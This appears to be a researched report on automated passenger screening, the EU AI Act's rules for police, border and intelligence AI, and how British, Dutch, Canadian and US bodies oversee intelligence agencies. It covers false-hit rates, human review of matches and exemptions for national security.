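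Correcting the facts isn't always enough, because a score calculated correctly from accurate facts can still be wrong about the person. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 people, only 8% of the alerts were right. An advocate must therefore be able to ask what share of people with this score turned out to be dangerous, and whether that share is high enough to justify a flight ban lasting years.

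A careless disclosure about one informant usually damages one investigation, but a leaked rule from a model could help everyone it screens evade it. That is a reason to keep the model's weights from the public. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a man's own address or travel history from him, although telling him which trips counted would reveal something about the model, and a determined group could learn more by comparing several people's letters.

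TSA's Quiet Skies programme, which ended in 2025, chose passengers for extra screening without a modern AI model. It used rules about travel patterns and other data, and could select people who were on no watchlist. According to testimony from Empower Oversight, a group that supports whistleblowers, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that TSA lacked enough central oversight of the programme and may not always have taken passengers off the Quiet Skies list when its own rules required it.

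How a person can challenge a decision depends on the evidence behind it, as a lawsuit filed in July 2026 illustrates. According to Biometric Update's *DHS accused of tracking immigration observers and retaliating through Global Entry*, Nicole Cleland was watching suspected immigration agents in Minnesota when one called her by name and said he had facial recognition. Three days later, DHS cancelled her membership of two faster-screening programmes without explanation. No court has tested her account, and the border agency denies that it cancels memberships in retaliation for protected speech. If DHS relied on a face match that linked her to somebody else's record, she could rebut it with her passport and fingerprints, but if it relied on the agent's report that she had obstructed him, she would need a video or a witness.

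## European Union law on passenger screening and police AI

Americans on the No Fly List won their limited right of appeal through lawsuits about that one list. The European Union (EU) has general rules instead. In 2022 its highest court set rules for how every member state may screen air passengers by computer, and the AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI used in policing and border control. Both the ruling and the Act require people to check the software's output, but the Act makes many exceptions for police and leaves out most intelligence work.

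### From a booking to a police check

A passenger name record (PNR) holds an airline's information about a booking, such as names, dates, itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage and travelling companions. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records for every flight into or out of the EU to a passenger information unit, a national office that looks for terrorists and serious criminals. Governments can extend this requirement to flights within the EU.

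The unit's software checks each record against databases, such as those of wanted people and stolen passports. It can also apply preset criteria, which are combinations of booking details that officers associate with a crime. A hypothetical example is a ticket bought in cash two days before departure, for a one-night stay, on a route that drug couriers use. Any record that matches is called a hit. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, a member of staff must then review each hit individually, and the unit passes it to the police or another authority only if the review confirms it. That authority decides whether to question, search or arrest the passenger. It may not base a decision that seriously affects someone on the automated check alone.

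A database hit can be wrong because the passenger shares a name with a wanted man, and checking the date of birth may settle that in a minute. With a criteria hit, the passenger does fit the criteria, for example by paying cash for a one-night trip, so the reviewer has to judge whether this is a courier or somebody going to a funeral. The booking may contain nothing that helps.

### Five false hits in six

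According to European Commission figures cited by the Court of Justice of the EU, at least five of every six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false hits. That rejection rate can't show what share of the hits the reviewers confirmed were right, because it is based on the reviewers' decisions and not on what the passengers were doing. Units could estimate that share by recording what police found each time they acted on a match.

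In Austria's early figures, reviewers confirmed fewer than one hit in 280, far below the EU-wide rate of one in six. Countries may count hits differently or search more broadly, so an EU-wide rate is a weak guide to the rate at any one unit.

The judges accepted that false hits limit the usefulness of screening, but found that they did not make it unsuitable, because it had already identified some passengers who presented a risk. They added that its suitability essentially depends on the human review working properly. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, regretted that the directive survived.

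The law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court never said how many false hits would be too many. A single limit would be hard to set because the acceptable number depends on what happens after a hit.

### What the Court required

In July 2017, a Belgian human rights association, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's passenger data law. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that Belgium lets associations challenge a law directly, without needing an affected person to bring the case. This helped because a passenger flagged by the software would probably never have known. Belgium's Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the EU court, which ruled on 21 June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains*.

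The Court of Justice of the EU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert. A looser reading would have let them check every passenger against intelligence databases and build detailed profiles of people merely because they wanted to fly. Officials must set the screening criteria in advance and aim them at people they might reasonably suspect. The criteria must consider circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt, and must not put any ethnic or religious group at a particular disadvantage, even through neutral wording. Units must also review the criteria regularly to reduce false hits.

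The Court ruled out machine learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that it might be impossible to tell why such a program had produced a hit. The reviewer could then not check the reasons for the hit, and the passenger could not show that it was discriminatory.

It is less clear whether a unit could train a model on past bookings, have an official approve it and then freeze it. Such a model doesn't change itself, so the wording of the ban may not cover it. But the Court's reasons would still count against it if it were as hard to understand as a model that does. A government that wants to use one could have the software list the booking details behind each hit, then plant false hits to test whether the list helps reviewers.

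Units need objective criteria for the review, consistent practice, and records of both the automated check and the human review. Reviewers must drop a hit if it doesn't support a reasonable suspicion or if the result seems discriminatory. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer. This rule helps only if reviewers disagree with the software, and the experiments on face matching suggest that people often accept a machine's mistakes. The required records would let an auditor check how often that happens. Verfassungsblog notes that data protection officers and national regulators must also have access to the criteria.

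### What a passenger can find out

Under the 2022 ruling, authorities must make sure that the passenger can understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. They don't have to reveal the criteria at that stage. If the passenger does go to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where there is a threat to State security.

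This is more generous than the No Fly List procedure, in which a traveller's lawyer normally can't see the classified file. But the exception could cover many terrorism cases, where the consequences of a hit are worst. Passengers whom the software linked to drugs, trafficking or fraud are the most likely to benefit.

Passengers also need to know that there was a hit. According to Verfassungsblog, the judgment implies that authorities must notify people of confirmed matches, though neither the directive nor most national laws expressly require this. Without notice, a passenger may assume that a customs search of their suitcase was random. Police can reasonably object to notifying a suspected courier during an investigation, but they could send the notice after it ends.

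The Court also required police who later want a particular passenger's record to get permission from an independent body first, except in justified urgent cases. Under the ruling, units may keep everyone's records for six months, instead of the five years the directive had allowed. After that, they may keep only records for which objective evidence suggests a link to terrorism or serious crime. Countries may screen all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat, and otherwise must have good reasons for the flights they select.

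### Slow compliance

Governments disliked the limit on screening passengers on flights within the EU. Czechia, which chaired their meetings in late 2022, told them there were "strong operational reasons" to continue this screening, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. Several delegations complained that covering only selected flights had significant disadvantages. One possible disadvantage is that traffickers could learn which routes are exempt and book those. Members of the European Parliament feared that governments were trying to get around the judgment. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that the Commission told them in November 2022 that governments wanted to comply.

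Almost three years after the ruling, the *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) found that some countries had started to adapt but that there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". The statement was issued by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection regulators. It contains no newer hit rates, so it can't show whether the ruling has reduced false hits.

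The Board also says that independent approval requires more than an independent officer inside the investigating authority, and that the approving body needs adequate staff, money and knowledge of police work. More controversially, it says that the facts behind the screening must be able to support a reasonable suspicion before the software runs. Governments could answer that screening exists to find people whom nobody suspects yet. The Board's reading would make sense for narrow criteria drawn from a known smuggling method, but it would rule out a general search for unusual bookings.

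The Board can't change national laws, and it reminded the Commission of its duty to monitor them. A 2025 EU regulation on passenger information partly fills the gap by setting criteria for selecting flights within the EU, and the Board considers these criteria consistent with the judgment.

### ETIAS, a travel permit with automated screening

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visitors before they travel. Citizens of 59 visa-exempt countries will need an authorisation to enter 30 European countries for a short stay, according to the Government of the Netherlands. They will apply online, giving details such as their passport number, education, occupation and certain criminal convictions.

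Software will compare each application with EU border and police databases, data from the police agencies Europol and Interpol, and a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or serious crime. It will also apply screening rules that combine characteristics such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and type of job to pick out groups that officials associate with a security, migration or epidemic risk.

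If there is no hit, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If there is a hit, staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, have up to 12 hours to check whether the data match the applicant. They clear mistaken hits and send the other applications to an office in one of the member states, where staff decide them manually. That office can ask for documents or, exceptionally, an interview. It normally has 96 hours from the application to decide, but the process can take up to 30 days if there is an interview. The office must assess the individual's risk and may never refuse someone automatically because of a screening rule.

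A hit on a screening rule has the same weakness as a hit on passenger criteria. Suppose 1% of visitors overstay, but 4% of male students in their twenties from a certain city do. The people flagged by a rule for this group have four times the usual risk, but 96% of them would still go home on time. The reviewer needs a fact about the applicant personally, such as a return ticket or a university place, because confirming that he belongs to the group doesn't help.

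The EU could measure how often the migration rules flag people wrongly. Officials could approve a random share of the applicants flagged only by one of these rules, then use the EU's new Entry/Exit System, which registers border crossings, to count how many overstayed. This trial would be too risky to run on suspected terrorists.

A refused ETIAS applicant will receive a notice naming the authority that decided, the ground for refusal and the way to appeal. The ground comes from a fixed list, so the notice may state only that the person poses a security risk. The applicant can appeal in the country that refused the application, under that country's law. In a 2020 case about visas, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a refusal based on another country's objection must name that country and give the specific ground and, where appropriate, the essence of the reasons. The court drew on that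 case in its passenger data ruling, and lawyers for rejected ETIAS applicants will probably do the same. Few people will sue in a foreign country over a holiday, so a low number of appeals won't show that the refusals were right.

These safeguards haven't yet been used on real applicants because ETIAS isn't running. The EU planned to start it in late 2026, but Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported in August that it had dropped that plan. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has since told governments to expect a launch in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*, a Serbian report. No date is fixed, although Poland is reportedly planning for April to June, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. The Ukrainian news agency УНІАН's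 *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026) attributes the delay to unfinished technical work on ETIAS and to problems with the Entry/Exit System, which caused long airport queues that summer.

### Which police tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act classes many police and border tools as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, such as face searches, tools that assess someone's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, and tools that assess the risk posed by a person who wants to enter the EU. The Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

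A company can declare that a tool on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The US Department of Homeland Security used a similar argument to exempt Palantir's address-finding tool. The EU exemption is stricter, because a tool that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. A company claiming the exemption must also document its reasons and register the tool, although amendments in 2026 shortened the registration form.

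The AI Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A passenger information unit that complies with *Ligue des droits humains* may well use criteria that officers wrote by hand, so its system could fall outside the Act. The judgment's safeguards would still apply, but the Act's requirements for impact assessment and registration would not.

### Two people for each match, with an exception

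Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

That requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Authorities in these areas run most face searches on the public, and a national parliament can exempt its own police. An exemption is easiest to defend when an officer beside a camera has only seconds to stop a wanted man, and much harder to defend when police search stored images in a burglary case, where a second check would take minutes. The face-matching experiments suggest that even then, a second reviewer adds little protection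 against mistaking close lookalikes.

The Act separately restricts police use of live face recognition in public places to finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must first have passed a law allowing it, and each use needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

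Police searching recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person must get approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the crime. A search using a picture of an unknown burglar would normally fall under this exception, so the kind of search that led to Alvi Choudhury's wrongful arrest in Britain would probably need no approval under EU law. The exception makes some sense, because a judge can't assess the evidence against somebody police haven't identified. However, a judge could require corroboration before the arrest.

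Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of such a search. The Act doesn't specify whether an officer can meet this requirement by glancing at the two pictures. Under Detroit's settlement, another visual comparison is not enough.

### Assessments, explanations and a closed register

Before first using most high-risk systems, a public body must write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, whom it may harm, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The body sends the results to the national regulator, but doesn't have to wait for permission. Since the 2026 amendments, the body can refer to, or copy from, its data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work, although a data protection assessment may contain little about wrongful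 arrest.

Outside audit is limited despite the number of duties. For police risk scores and border tools, the company that makes the system checks its own compliance before selling it. Regulators can demand documents afterwards and, under certain conditions, the source code, but they can find a biased system only if they have the staff to look for one.

A person affected by a high-risk system can ask the authority to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Police can withhold an explanation where EU or national law restricts this right. Separate EU rules on police data also let them delay or omit telling people about the AI, so some people will not know to ask for an explanation.

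The public won't be able to look up the tools either. Companies and public bodies must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can read. Reporters discovered the downgrades at US Homeland Security by comparing two public inventories, which they could not do with entries in the secure section. A complete ban on public access is hard to justify, because publishing a tool's name and purpose would rarely help someone evade it, though publishing its match threshold could.

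Equality bodies and other rights watchdogs can still request documents. Under the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they send these requests to the market regulator, which must obtain the documents from the company or police force where necessary. The watchdogs keep any power they have under other laws to request documents directly.

### Later deadlines

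The same amendments postponed the main high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans, including the limits on live face recognition | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for new police and border systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for systems that public authorities already use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
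| Duties for AI in ETIAS and other large EU databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

A police force that buys a face search system in November 2027 would have until August 2030 to comply. A force that buys the same type a month later, when new types must comply at once, may get the extra time too. The grace period covers further copies of a type already on the market, as long as the design stays the same. If ETIAS starts in spring 2027, any AI in it could run for more than three years before the Act's requirements apply.

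The amendments did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the right to an explanation. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems for police and border use don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

### Where police work ends

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who uses it, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. The Act's preamble explains how the exclusion applies to systems with several uses.

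| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An intelligence service uses a commercial face search tool only to find foreign spies | No |
| Police use the same tool to find a burglar | Yes |
| A company sells one tool for both purposes | Yes, but not to the intelligence service's own use |
| An army lends its video analysis software to police for a football match | Yes, for as long as the police use it |

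It is hard to tell whether the AI Act covers a terrorism investigation, because terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security. The Act applies if detectives run a face search to find a bomber, but probably doesn't if the domestic intelligence service runs the same search. In Ireland the national police force is also the security service, so the Act could apply to some of its searches and not others.

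Intelligence services also share information with the police. Suppose a service gets a name from a face search and passes it on as a tip. The police haven't used the AI system themselves, so the two-person check and the approval rule probably don't apply, and the officers may not know that the name came from a search for similar faces. A national law could easily fix this by requiring the service to tell the police that the tip rests on an AI match and how often the system is wrong.

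EU law can apply to measures that a government describes as national security. In its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU considered automated analysis of phone and internet records to detect terrorist threats. It required a person to re-examine each positive result before the authorities acted against an individual. EU law applied because the state had required telecoms companies to process the data. It normally doesn't apply when an intelligence service analyses data that it collected itself.

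The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, opened its own treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can also join. Its national security exclusion is worded more softly than the AI Act's. Governments don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty doesn't cover national defence.

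The difference matters less than it appears, because the treaty creates no court where individuals can bring claims, and European intelligence services must comply with the European Convention on Human Rights anyway, as the Strasbourg court's rulings on bulk interception show. But a service that follows only these general principles has no fixed duty to test its software, record each use or have two people confirm a match.

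### The security services' case and the reply

The services' legal argument is strong because, under the EU's founding treaty, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so the AI Act could hardly have regulated it fully. They also have practical reasons. Registering a tool in a database that the Commission can read would reveal a service's capabilities to more people, and a foreign partner that supplied the tool might stop sharing. Analysts may need to adapt software within hours during an attack, while the Act expects a new compliance check after a substantial change. The services can also argue that national bodies with security clearance already supervise them.

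Critics reply that governments decide what counts as national security, and that an excluded system has no register entry for anyone to question. They can also point out that the Act already protects police secrecy with a closed register and limits on what people can learn. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't explain why intelligence services need a complete exclusion, since testing a system's error rate and letting an analyst reject its output reveal nothing to the public.

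Much of this disagreement is about who enforces the rules. A national parliament could impose the AI Act's testing, logging and review duties on its intelligence service and have a national overseer with security clearance enforce them. That would respect the treaty without giving the Commission access to the files. Emergency changes could take effect immediately and be checked within 48 hours, as the Act already allows for some police searches.

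The same overseer could check whether services apply the national security exclusion too broadly. Each service would log every time it relied on national security to use an AI system outside the Act, and the overseer would examine a random 50 of these uses a year. If ten turned out to be ordinary police work, critics would have evidence that the exclusion was being misused. If none did, the true share of ordinary police work would be unlikely to exceed about 6%, and the services could report this without revealing any individual case.

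## Independent oversight of intelligence agencies

Britain, the Netherlands and Canada have overseers with security clearance who read intelligence services' files, question their staff and publish criticism. Secrecy therefore doesn't rule out audit, although it limits who can do it and how much the public learns. But governments set up these bodies to decide whether a service may tap a phone or copy a database. The overseers have much less experience checking the AI that a service later runs on the data.

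### The British double lock

When MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, wants to intercept someone's messages, it applies to the Home Secretary, who decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews that decision. Under this "double lock", the warrant normally takes effect only if both approve. In an emergency the Home Secretary can issue it alone, but the commissioner must decide whether to approve it within three working days. For police hacking, a chief officer makes the first decision instead of the Home Secretary.

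The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects how agencies use their powers. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) shows that they considered 6,543 applications for interception, hacking and bulk data warrants in 2024 and refused ten. They also refused three of 144 requests to retain confidential communications between lawyers and clients.

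A refusal rate of 0.15% could mean that the judges approve applications with little scrutiny, or that agencies prepare carefully because they know a judge will read the application. The judges asked for clarification in 93 cases and approved most of them after getting more information or a revised application, so refusals alone understate their influence. IPCO could test how closely the judges check applications by planting errors, such as resubmitting old applications with a key fact removed.

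The commissioners may have too little time to review applications. In October 2024 IPCO cut their number from 15 to 13 and their annual commitment from 90 days each to 80, which reduced the total by 23%, to 1,040 days. If they did nothing else, they would have just over an hour for each of the 6,543 applications. That may be enough for one suspect's phone but not for a database covering millions of people. However, only 239 of the applications were for bulk powers, so the commissioners can spend longer on those.

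These figures are also relevant to the objection that safeguards are too slow. Agencies used the urgent procedure for about 9% of interception warrants and 19% of hacking warrants. In the other cases they could wait for a judge, although the figures don't show whether they ever lost a lead by waiting.

### Errors, missing papers and false information

Inspectors can look at what an agency did, whereas a judge who approves a warrant sees only what it plans to do. IPCO carried out 36 inspections of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence in 2024. A rising error count can be a sign of better checking. The three agencies' errors rose from 222 in 2023 to 333 in 2024, and most of the increase came from MI5's use of bulk personal datasets. MI5 had begun to check more strictly the reasons its staff record for examining these datasets, and most of the errors it found were typing mistakes.

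More worryingly, MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, could not find a considerable number of USB sticks, laptops and similar devices. Some may have held top secret material, although most had encryption or a PIN. MI5 also discovered that some covert cameras had kept taking pictures after their authorisation ended, which no judge could have caught when approving the surveillance.

IPCO notifies a person of an error only if it caused them significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. It found no such error in 2024. Most people whom an agency wrongly watches will therefore never learn of the surveillance and can't contest it, so inspection may be their only protection.

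British law requires agencies to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) the documents it needs, but in 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused to hand over papers that officials had cited in applications for certain authorisations. No public authority had refused such a request before. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, formally demanded the papers, and a new Foreign Secretary released them that September, about ten months after the inspection that prompted the request.

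False information is harder for an oversight body to deal with than a refusal. According to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, the BBC reported that MI5 had given IPCO false information to persuade it to change a report on MI5's handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent. IPCO said MI5 had misled it. Leveson sent a closed report on the case to the Prime Minister, the Home Secretary and the courts in July 2026, and Parliament received an open version, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). An agency can mislead inspectors more easily when they rely on its explanations instead of its original records.

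Governments can also respond to a finding by changing the rule that was broken. IPCO concluded that MI5 and GCHQ had made an error by disregarding a code of practice when they invited telecoms companies to volunteer communications data. Leveson accepted that strict compliance would be unworkable, and the government dropped the provision in June 2025. The audit at least made a disputed secret practice public before the rule changed.

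### The Dutch board and committee

The Netherlands splits oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. A minister must permit the civilian service (AIVD) or the military service (MIVD) to use a special power such as hacking. A small board called the TIB then reviews the permission before the service acts, and its ruling is binding (TIB, 2025). Permission usually lasts three months. A separate committee, the CTIVD, checks during and after the operation whether the service followed the rules.

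The TIB can ask for more information or a presentation before it decides. It reports that it assessed 4,445 requests in 2024 and more than that in 2025.

The CTIVD has no decision of its own to defend, because it didn't approve the operations it inspects. The British arrangement makes it easier for the people who approve warrants to learn from inspections. IPCO is building software that will let commissioners flag a warrant for inspectors to follow up.

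A temporary law that took effect in 2024 changed Dutch oversight of investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. The intelligence services had argued that advance approval was too rigid for pursuing hackers who keep switching servers. The law moved some checks from before an operation to during it, and gave the services a right to appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Their first appeal took up a lot of the small board's capacity.

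The CTIVD also gained binding power over how long the services may use some bulk datasets, which are large collections of personal data mostly about people the services have no interest in. The services may keep datasets obtained through special powers for 18 months. After that, they need the minister's permission for each further year, which the CTIVD can block. The committee's ordinary findings still don't bind the services. The government is now preparing a permanent revision of the main intelligence law.

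CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD*, published in June 2026, examines how the services handle bulk datasets. It found that important safeguards were not in order. Nobody had central control of the data, and the services had failed to recognise some collections as bulk datasets. In several cases staff could open restricted data without authorisation or after their authorisation had ended, which was unlawful. The committee considered the legal safeguards adequate but found fault with how the services applied them. The services are now building software that will automatically end a user's access when their permission expires.

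The report has no classified version or annex. Leveson also covered everything in his 2024 report, without the separate confidential letter he had sent the Prime Minister in earlier years. Auditors can evidently describe unlawful access and lost devices without naming a source or a target. But although Leveson submitted his report in July 2025, the government didn't publish it until that December, almost a year after the period it covers. A 2024 law also exempted IPCO from freedom of information requests, so outsiders can't use them to get more information.

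### *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*

In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights set out the safeguards that a government must have when it intercepts communications in bulk. Campaigners and journalists had brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed how GCHQ collected data from internet cables. The judges accepted that a country may intercept in bulk, but divided the process into four stages:

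1. the service collects communications and stores them for a time;
2. it applies selectors, such as an email address, to pick some of them out;
3. analysts examine what the selectors found;
4. the service keeps, uses or shares the results.

The intrusion on privacy grows at each stage, so the Court required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must approve the interception when the service defines the interception's purpose and scope. The service must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate. An independent authority must supervise the whole process, and people must be able to have it reviewed independently afterwards.

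Before the double lock, British law failed in three ways. Ministers approved warrants without independent authorisation, applications did not have to state the categories of selector the agency would use, and agencies did not need prior internal authorisation for selectors linked to an identifiable person. The Court did not require a judge to approve every selector, because agencies use a great many and change them often.

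### When the model comes after the warrant

A judge can understand a selector such as a phone number fairly easily, but a model that ranks everyone in the data by how closely they resemble known spies is much harder to assess. Suppose a service lawfully collects records on 5,000,000 people, 50 of whom are spies. Some months later it builds a model that flags 5,000 people, including 40 of the spies, so less than 1% of the flags are correct. The judge who approved the collection couldn't have considered that figure, because the model didn't exist yet.

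The Court's reasoning arguably covers the model, since the model selects people for analysts to examine. But an intelligence service can list its categories of selector without disclosing how often the model is wrong.

British law requires a bulk warrant to list the "operational purposes" for which staff may examine the data, and a narrow purpose could rule out some later uses. But the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) reports that the agencies include the full range of purposes in the vast majority of bulk warrants and have never applied to modify one. IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the purposes for bulk interception could be more specific. A warrant that allows staff to examine data to counter espionage could cover both a search for one phone number and the use of a model to rank millions of people.

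Warrant renewals could close much of this gap. British bulk interception warrants last six months, so an agency could attach to each renewal application a list of the models it had run on the data, with test results, the number of people flagged and the share that analysts confirmed. Models may change more often than that, so agencies could also report any change that substantially alters who gets flagged and let inspectors check urgent changes afterwards.

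Since 2024 Britain has had lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A draft code suggested that using data to build and test machine learning models could be relevant to whether a dataset qualifies. IPCO agreed, but warned that this use might count against a dataset, depending on what the model is for. For example, publicly available holiday photographs seem fairly harmless as a test of image compression, but much less so as training material for face recognition.

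Secrecy makes it hard to audit a service's searches of data that another organisation holds. IPCO accepts that auditing this access may be technically impossible or highly undesirable, because the service doesn't want to leave a record of who it is looking for. The service could still log each search on its own computers for inspectors to read, but those logs wouldn't show whether the other organisation's data were accurate.

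### What the overseers have examined so far

IPCO (2025) announced a formal "scope of interest" in AI, under which inspectors ask whether AI increases the number of people an authority can investigate and how it affects the privacy of suspects and bystanders. The scope covers tools that help write warrant applications, analyse the data or decide what to delete, including AI features in ordinary office software. The 2024 annual report explains this approach but gives no findings about any particular AI system.

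The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from the Technology Advisory Panel of experts that advises IPCO, sets out more detailed questions. It asks what harm false positives and false negatives would do, whether people can realistically inspect results as fast as the model produces them, and whether one model's output goes into another without anyone checking it. Without that check, an early mistake could later look like independent evidence. The aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, so an agency can ignore it.

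Between January and March 2019, the Dutch oversight body CTIVD assessed where automated data analysis created a risk of unlawful conduct, and used the result to decide what to inspect next. CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage III* followed with a sample check of such analysis. CTIVD (2021) then examined automated tools for searching open sources, including the reliability of their data. The 2026 review of bulk datasets warns that AI could make the data more useful and the intrusion greater. That review covers whether the services handle data lawfully, not how often their models are right.

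Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine any federal department's security or intelligence work. An earlier review covered the border agency's screening of air passengers, which relied partly on preset scenarios much like the EU's criteria. NSIRA found that the agency's records were too poor to verify whether it had selected all passengers lawfully. It also found that the agency had not always justified distinctions based on characteristics such as age or national origin, which created a risk of discrimination.

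In January 2026 NSIRA told ministers that it was reviewing how the security agencies use and govern AI. It said it might inspect some technical systems itself, which could be an improvement on reading policies and records. A separate Intelligence Commissioner approves some Canadian surveillance in advance, and those decisions are binding.

### A US board with one member

The closest American equivalent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises on new policies. It can see classified documents and interview officials, and can ask the Attorney General to subpoena outsiders. It can recommend that an agency stop a programme but can't order it to.

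In 2014, the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Checking the agency's claims about the programme's value required access to secret files, which the board had. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board recommended ending the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

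Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written under the Biden administration, proposes that Congress either extend the board's role to all national security AI or create a similar body, because the federal rules exempt national security systems. The overseer would review systems from the initial decision to use them onwards. Agencies would have to notify the overseer of every existing and proposed system, and it would have an explicit right to information about training data, testing and models.

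The board would need to be much larger to do this. At the end of 2023 it had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Among its members, only the chair worked full-time. It had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups since 2007. Its remit also leaves out AI that agencies use for purposes other than counterterrorism, such as some counterintelligence work.

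In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, which left it without the three members it needs for a quorum. Two of the removed members sued. A district judge ruled in their favour that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. In 2026 the board still had only one member, who publicly backed the government's warrantless surveillance powers under Section 702, a law aimed at foreigners abroad. A single member with clearance can still read files and publish an opinion, but there is no colleague on the board to disagree with it.

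British judicial commissioners are better protected from dismissal, since removing one during a term normally requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament, but their budget is less secure. The Home Secretary, whose warrants they review, allocated the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) £15.31 million for 2025–26, about 4% less than the year before. IPCO warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

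| Body | When it checks | What it can examine | Are its decisions binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCO (Britain) | Before, during and after | Applications, documents, staff and systems | Warrant refusals are; inspection findings generally aren't |
| TIB (Netherlands) | Before | Requests, extra information and presentations | Yes, with a right of appeal in some cases |
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | During and after | Files, staff and direct access to systems | Mostly no, but yes on extended use of some bulk datasets |
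| NSIRA (Canada) | Mainly after | Classified and legally privileged information, but not cabinet secrets | No |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | During and after, with advice beforehand | Classified documents and staff, for counterterrorism | No |

A right to see information should normally cover a model's code and test results. Measuring the model's error rate, as the National Physical Laboratory did for police face recognition, also takes suitable computers, test data and people who know how to do it.

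### Technical skill, and an offer from OpenAI

IPCO's advisory panel has six members, each contracted for 20 days a year, or 120 in total. The three intelligence agencies had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024–25, as Computer Weekly reports. Three of the panel members are academics, and the others have backgrounds in the defence industry or the intelligence services. Former insiders know what to look for, but they may share the agencies' assumptions. Much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, so outsiders can't judge how critical it is.

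Experts also help only if they are consulted. According to Computer Weekly, Leveson did not consult the panel before approving an order that led Apple to withdraw a form of strong encryption from Britain. The panel's chair, Muffy Calder, would not discuss that case but says IPCO consults the panel appropriately.

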